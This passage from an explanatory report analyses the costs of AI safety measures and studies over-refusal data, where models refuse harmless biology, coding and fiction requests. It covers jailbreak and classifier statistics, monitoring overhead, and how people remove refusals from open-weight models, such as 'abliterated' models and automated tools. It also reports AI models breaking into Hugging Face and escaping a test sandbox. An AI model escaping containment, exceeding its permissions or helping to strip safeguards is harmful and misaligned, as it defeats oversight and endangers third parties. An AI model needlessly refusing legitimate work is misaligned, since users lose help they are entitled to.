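A lower refusal rate isn't always an improvement. In the sequence test, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing and let every toxin through. Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins, compared with 83% for Sonnet 5, but made only about a sixth as many needless refusals. A better model can therefore lower the alignment tax while keeping most of the protection.

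Tests of the model alone can also miss refusals. About half of Opus 5's refusals in the *Door-in-the-Face* study came from a separate filter that blocked the prompt before it reached the model. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but customers don't benefit from that when the filter blocks their prompts.

Instead of refusing, Anthropic's Claude Fable models often use a "fallback", in which a less capable model answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on a test of agents' work, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks. If the diverted tasks were as hard as the others, the fallbacks lowered the overall pass rate by 0.8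 percentage points. The safeguards had a far larger effect on graduate-level science questions, lowering Fable 5's score from 93% to 56%.

### Computing cost and delay

Many safeguards are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers" cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a replacement that adds about 1%.

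Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages, as auto mode does in Claude Code. Here the first stage is a probe, a very simple program that reads the internal signals a model produces as it writes and takes almost no extra compute. Only the exchanges it flags go to a classifier that needs more compute. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that separate classifiers took 50 to 90 milliseconds per check, while a probe that shared the model's own computation added about four.

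Other safeguards cause delays that a user could notice. *ADTGuard* (2026) checks an answer as the model writes it, which lengthened a request with a long answer from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, or 12%. *StepGuard* (2026) checks each action an agent takes, which added 2.5 seconds per task, about 7% of the total time, on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) is designed around what users will tolerate, and aims to finish 90% of its checks within 100 milliseconds so that nobody notices them. People have no reason to evade a check that they can't detect and that almost never stops them.

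The alignment tax can be much higher inside the laboratories. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of training and testing, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI also incurred a time-to-deployment tax, because it paused one kind of training for two weeks and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

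The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that after OpenAI imposed stricter rules on its Astra models, the computing allocated to them fell by 59% in a week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%. OpenAI had suspended much of the Astra work until it met the new rules, so the shift may not reflect people choosing to avoid a high alignment tax.

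### Which safety measures a deployer would keep

Herley's test for security advice also works for deployers. Let C be the yearly cost of a safety measure, including computing, delay and lost customers, and Δp the amount by which it lowers the yearly chance of an incident. If the incident would cost the deployer D and other people S, the measure is worthwhile for the deployer when

C < Δp·D

but worthwhile for everyone together when

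C < Δp·(D + S)

A deployer will drop a safety measure that costs it more than it saves, even if the measure's total benefit to society exceeds its cost. Suppose a firm sells a chemistry assistant, and a filter against dangerous requests costs it $20,000 a year. The filter lowers the yearly chance of a serious misuse by one percentage point. Such a misuse would cost the firm $500,000 and strangers $10 million. The filter therefore prevents an expected $105,000 in losses a year, but only $5,000 of that would fall on the firm, so the firm does better without it. A check that stops the assistant from deleting customers' files might also cost $20,000 a year. If it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 million claim against the firm by five percentage points, it saves the firm an expected $50,000 a year, and the firm will keep it.

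The test therefore predicts that deployers will give up protection for strangers first. Legal liability could change that. In the example, the filter becomes worthwhile for the firm if the firm has to pay for at least 15% of the harm to strangers.

Competition makes the problem worse in two ways. It raises C, because refused customers can leave. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. It also lowers the benefit to strangers, because people with bad intentions can switch too. In *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.7 refused 97% of all the biology prompts, harmless or not, while DeepSeek R1 refused none in the standard wording. Moonshot's cuts have the same limitation. DeepSeek reports that its open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks. On that test alone, Moonshot's cuts lowered the best score among the two companies' freely available models by 4.8 points, half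 as much as they lowered K3.1 Pro's own score.

Moonshot accepted the loss even though the benefit goes mainly to strangers. It may have wanted to do the right thing, but it probably also had a fair amount to lose from a hacking scandal. K3 had already drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox, and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips.

### Why buyers might want safer models

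*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment could make AI systems more useful, and that developers would then adopt it without persuasion. Preference training is the best example. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and most of OpenAI's customers chose InstructGPT over unaligned models of similar size.

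But customers liked InstructGPT because it did what they asked. Leike noted that the comparison left out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate work. The success of preference training therefore shows that buyers want a model that follows their instructions, but not whether they want one that refuses other people's instructions.

Some taxes have also fallen quickly. Anthropic's newer classifiers cut both computing costs and needless refusals by around 90% or more. If these taxes keep falling, more safety measures will pass the deployer's test even if nobody cares more about strangers than they do now. Progress has been uneven, though. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. More capable models can also require new safeguards. OpenAI added monitoring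 to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost".

Buyers may also pay for reliability and legal protection. A bank that faces a lawsuit over a chatbot's bad advice could itself lose a lot, so it might accept slower answers in return for fewer mistakes. This is a good reason to expect demand for measures that protect the deployer and its customers, but a weaker reason to expect demand for a filter against bioweapons, unless the law makes the bank liable for misuse.

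### How customers and laboratories have reacted

There is little direct evidence of how buyers react, and most of it shows what laboratories did after complaints or false alarms. Leike cited OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as an example of lost customers. It launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less than either. Leike cautioned that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

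Complaints did change Claude Fable 5. At first, it had hidden safeguards that limited its help with developing advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reports that open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected sharply, and that Anthropic then made the safeguards visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers, so the change did not necessarily reduce the burden on them.

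Two months later, Anthropic announced a change that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, mainly to help with everyday questions about health and education (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still would not help with virology or toxicology. With Opus 5, Anthropic similarly lifted Fable 5's block on finding flaws in source code, which defenders often need to do, but kept it for compiled programs, where the work is more often used for attacks.

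In both cases Anthropic removed restrictions that mostly affected harmless users and kept the ones that protect strangers from the worst attacks. A company strictly applying the deployer's test might have dropped the virology block, since few of its customers would suffer in a pandemic that the block helped to prevent. But Anthropic trains the model and would bear much of the blame for a disaster, so it has more to fear than a small deployer with an obscure product.

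A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass on the 20% cost of its internal monitoring to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Customers therefore have one less reason to leave, but OpenAI has to absorb the expense while competing with Anthropic, which said at the time that it had no need to slow down.

None of these cases shows how many customers left because of a safety measure, or why the others stayed. A laboratory could measure the departures by testing filters the way Google tested browser warnings. It would randomly give some customers a slightly looser filter that raises fewer false alarms, then compare how many in each group cancelled within three months. If 5% cancelled under the looser filter, a trial with about 8,200 customers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6% under the stricter one.

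## Developers who remove or switch off a model's safety features

A developer who finds a safety measure too burdensome can sometimes weaken it instead of switching to another model. Developers also weaken safety by accident when they fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. What the model's maker can do about it differs between the two cases.

| | Does the developer mean to weaken safety? | Can the model's maker prevent it? |
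|---|---|---|
| A deployer turns down an optional filter | Yes | Yes |
| Someone modifies an open-weight model so that it refuses less | Yes | No |
| A developer fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose | No | Partly, if the maker hosts the model |

### Optional filters

Google and Microsoft both sell access to AI models with adjustable filters for hate speech, sexual material and similar content. Microsoft turns the filters on by default, while Google leaves them off for Gemini 2.5 and later models because, according to its *Safety settings*, the models themselves are safe enough for most uses. Google stopped applying the filters by default to new models in September 2024, a change that Willison welcomed.

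By default, Microsoft's filters block hate, violence, sexual and self-harm content of at least medium severity. Customers can change the threshold. In early 2025, they needed Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*.

There appear to be no public figures on how many customers change these settings. Any such figures would be hard to compare across providers because the defaults differ. A customer who never looks at the settings gets no extra filters from Gemini and all of them from Microsoft, without weighing the drawbacks in either case.

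Some customers complain about the burden of safety filters. Rehman (2025) wrote on a Microsoft support forum that a company's chatbots could not process valid customer information, and a Microsoft representative blamed the default filters. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro and FlashThink limitations*, a fiction writer called RandomGuy objected that Gemini still blocked strong language with the filters off.

The filters are also a crude way to reduce expected loss. Google's filters rate how likely content is to be unsafe, and Microsoft's rate how severe it is, but expected loss depends on both. Suppose one message has a 90% chance of being an insult that does $1 of harm, and another has a 10% chance of being advice that does $1,000 of harm. The expected losses are 90 cents and $100, yet a filter that blocks only messages likely to be unsafe would stop the first and allow the second. A deployer who turns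 such a filter off may lose less protection than the filter's name suggests.

### How many modified models there are

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can change it so that it stops refusing requests. To count such models, Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) labelled with words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered", "jailbreak", "unaligned", "roleplay" or "abliterated" (a common term for a model whose refusals someone has removed). By September 2025 there were 8,608, less than half a percent of the site's two million models.

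For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched more widely, using 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese. An AI model then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as false matches. Sokhansanj did not remove false matches this way, so the 8,608 may include role-play models that still have their safety training. If 30% of the 8,608 were also false matches, about 6,000 would remain.

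Journalists have reported newer counts based on fewer labels. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives one for May 2026, and Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) gives another for July.

| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Repositories that matched the search terms, to September 2025 | 8,608 |
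| 10a Labs | Repositories judged relevant, January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 |
| 10a Labs | Original modified models among these | 3,471 |
| NPR | Models listed as "abliterated", May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", July 2026 | Over 6,500 |

Most of the 12,360 are copies compressed to run on ordinary computers, so the number of original models is a better measure of how often people remove safety features.

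All the sources that track the number of modified models show it growing fast. NPR reports that Hugging Face had only about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024. According to 10a Labs, developers published about 89 original modified models a month until a tool that automates the work appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The cost explanation predicts such a rise when a task becomes much easier. But the tool accounted for only about 54% of new models in early 2026. The remaining 155 or so a month were still well above the earlier 89, although some of their makers may have used the tool without saying so.

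Modified models account for a small share of downloads. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of them, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models, which had more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. Downloads of modified models are equal to about 1.4% of that total. This comparison is rough because the two counts cover different periods and Sokhansanj had no download figures for a tenth of the repositories.

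### Whether removal makes a model worse

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with an average of 80.0% of the prompts, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Larger modified models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones, so a person who runs a small model on a good home computer loses little compliance with unsafe prompts.

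Removing safeguards would burden developers if it also damaged the model. Sokhansanj concluded that developers can remove them without losing capability, because only 3.2% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense. The unmodified models produced no faulty answers, but they refused most of the prompts, and a refusal leaves little room for error. A fluent answer to a dangerous question also doesn't show that the model can still do mathematics or write software. Ordinary ability tests on the same models before and after the change would give better evidence. Sokhansanj cites earlier research in which such tests showed no substantial loss, so any loss is probably small, but this study doesn't measure it.

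For many people, running any model on their own computer is a greater burden. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models this way. Members complained of difficult installation and weaker models. One calculated that a laptop would have to run nonstop for six years to become cheaper than paying OpenAI. But another had processed eight billion tokens (short pieces of text) for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest online service would have charged $400.

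Refusals are a much smaller burden for most people. The office worker in the earlier example lost 11 minutes a year to them, too little to justify spending an afternoon installing a modified model. The biologist who lost 55 hours might find it worthwhile. If people weigh their time this way, modified models should appeal mainly to those whose work or hobbies often trigger refusals.

### Motives

The forum discussions partly support that prediction. Some members called the safety filters of commercial models "paternalistic", and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used modified models for horror stories and erotic role-play, which commercial models often refuse. But censorship was a fairly minor topic. Lee and colleagues coded 34 passages about it, 129 about privacy and 144 about cost. Privacy is a reason to run a model locally, but not to remove its refusals.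 One member, for example, used AI in therapy and had to keep patients' words off other companies' servers.

The discussions date from 2023 to January 2025 and come from one forum, whose members may not be typical. They are still better evidence of motives than most model descriptions, which are often advertisements.

Security researchers and content moderators have reason to want fewer refusals because their work involves malicious code or hate speech. A startup called Abliteration sells access to modified models to such customers. Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that the company is evidently aiming at developers frustrated by the caution of models like Claude Fable 5. Its models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, also offers controls that let customers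 set their own limits. Buyers like these want to choose the restrictions rather than have none.

Some developers remove a model's safeguards because it refuses harmless requests, or because they want to use it for fiction or professional research. These reasons fit the same explanation as rejected security advice, because the safeguards get in the way of harmless work and bring the user little benefit. If models refused fewer harmless requests, these developers would have less reason to remove the safeguards.

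Objections to imposed values fit the burden explanation less well. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated tool for removing safety features, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. Fewer false refusals wouldn't answer either objection, because he doesn't think those entities should decide at all.

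Some refusals also have little to do with safety. *R1dacted* (2025) describes politically sensitive questions that Chinese models refuse but other models answer factually. Removing those refusals removes political censorship, but the model is still included in counts of modified models. Chinese models make up 38% of the modified repositories that 10a Labs found, though 10a Labs thinks developers chose them mainly because they were widely available.

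Other people want a model that will help them do harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended modified models. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. An AI model did the sorting and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the 25% is uncertain. The figure also covers only published code, and criminals may prefer to keep working tools private.

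In one sense, the burden of safety features also explains why people remove them for harmful use, since a model's refusals inconvenience fraudsters too. But Herley's remedy of less burdensome precautions doesn't apply, because the safeguard is meant to inconvenience fraudsters.

### Safety lost by accident

In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety even when the training examples were harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in two open-weight models after training on school mathematics, judging the sentiment of short texts, and code.

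A developer who tests only the quality of a model's output can miss a large loss of safety after fine-tuning. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data raised one speech model's rate of obeying harmful requests by 53 percentage points but lowered its score on a reasoning test by only five. *SPQR* (2025) describes a similar pattern in image generators, where image quality often stayed the same or improved while harmful output returned.

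Nobody knows how common this is in products people use. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, but its sample favours well-documented ones and includes some that developers deliberately made less safe. The size of the loss of safety is also hard to predict. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) shows that it varies with the data, the settings and the random numbers used in training.

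The burden of keeping safety features does little to explain these developers' choices, because they didn't know they were giving anything up. Information would help them more than it helps people who have already decided against a precaution. A loss of 53 points would produce about 27 extra unsafe answers in a test of 50 prompts, and one person could grade those answers in an hour, though smaller losses would take longer to find. A developer who has spent weeks on fine-tuning could easily spare that hour, and would benefit from the test if the product is for public use.

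### What the counts leave out

Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people download each model, and someone who starts a new cloud computer each day may download the same model each time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) relies on internal figures with the duplicates removed, because the public ones are less precise. Thousands of people can also use a single download if a company builds a product on it. Once a model is on somebody's own computer, its maker can't see what they ask it.

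The applications on GitHub are slightly better evidence of actual use. Their number rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the automated tool appeared, around when software for running models at home became easier to use. This suggests that the difficulty of running modified models had held people back more than a shortage of such models.

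None of the counts measures harm. NPR mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack. Such reports show that some people intend harm, but not how often a modified model gave them something they couldn't have found elsewhere. To estimate that, investigators would have to record which AI model, if any, was involved in each crime and whether it made a difference.

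The counts also omit safeguards that deployers add themselves. In a 2026 survey by the security company Darktrace, 60% of organisations controlled who could use AI tools, 42% monitored their models, and 34% filtered prompts or otherwise controlled inputs and outputs (Darktrace's *The Attack Surface*). The survey covered organisations that use AI, not only those that build products with it, and Darktrace sells security products. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study based on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews, found that teams made AI agents reliable mainly through the design of the system surrounding the model.

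A firm that has turned off a provider's filter may have replaced it with one that suits its product better. By the deployer's test, though, it is less likely to have added controls that mainly protect strangers. These figures don't show how many firms have added such controls.

### Hosted and downloaded models

A company that runs a model on its own computers can make some safeguards optional and others compulsory. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, no customer can turn off its protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. This division is sensible because the maker of a violent video game can judge how much menacing dialogue its players will accept, but it wouldn't bear most of the harm if someone used its chatbot to plan an attack.

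The publisher of an open-weight model can't enforce that division. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a host can send a fix to every user of a closed model, while users of a downloaded model may never install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the spread of open-weight models can't be reversed. According to 10a Labs, other people repackage each original modified model an average of 2.4 times, so deleting the original leaves the copies available.

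Websites that host models still have some influence. Three accounts published 52% of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs found. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, though copies of its models remain elsewhere. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others. The *International AI Safety Report* describes such removals as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

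Taking down a model deters people by adding the burden of finding another copy, and those with the least to gain give up first. Suppose the search takes two hours, which costs $60 if the person's time is worth $30 an hour. A novelist who would gain $20 from the model gives up, and so does a bored teenager who wanted to cause trouble. A fraudster who expects to make $5,000 keeps looking. Some forum members also expected removals to push people towards less trustworthy sources, where a download might contain malware.

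A publisher can make a safeguard harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with cyberattacks. NPR reports that in early research, filtering out material about biological weapons made a model give harmful information less often. Removing such a model's refusals would not restore the missing knowledge, but someone with the right documents and enough computing power could still train the model on them.
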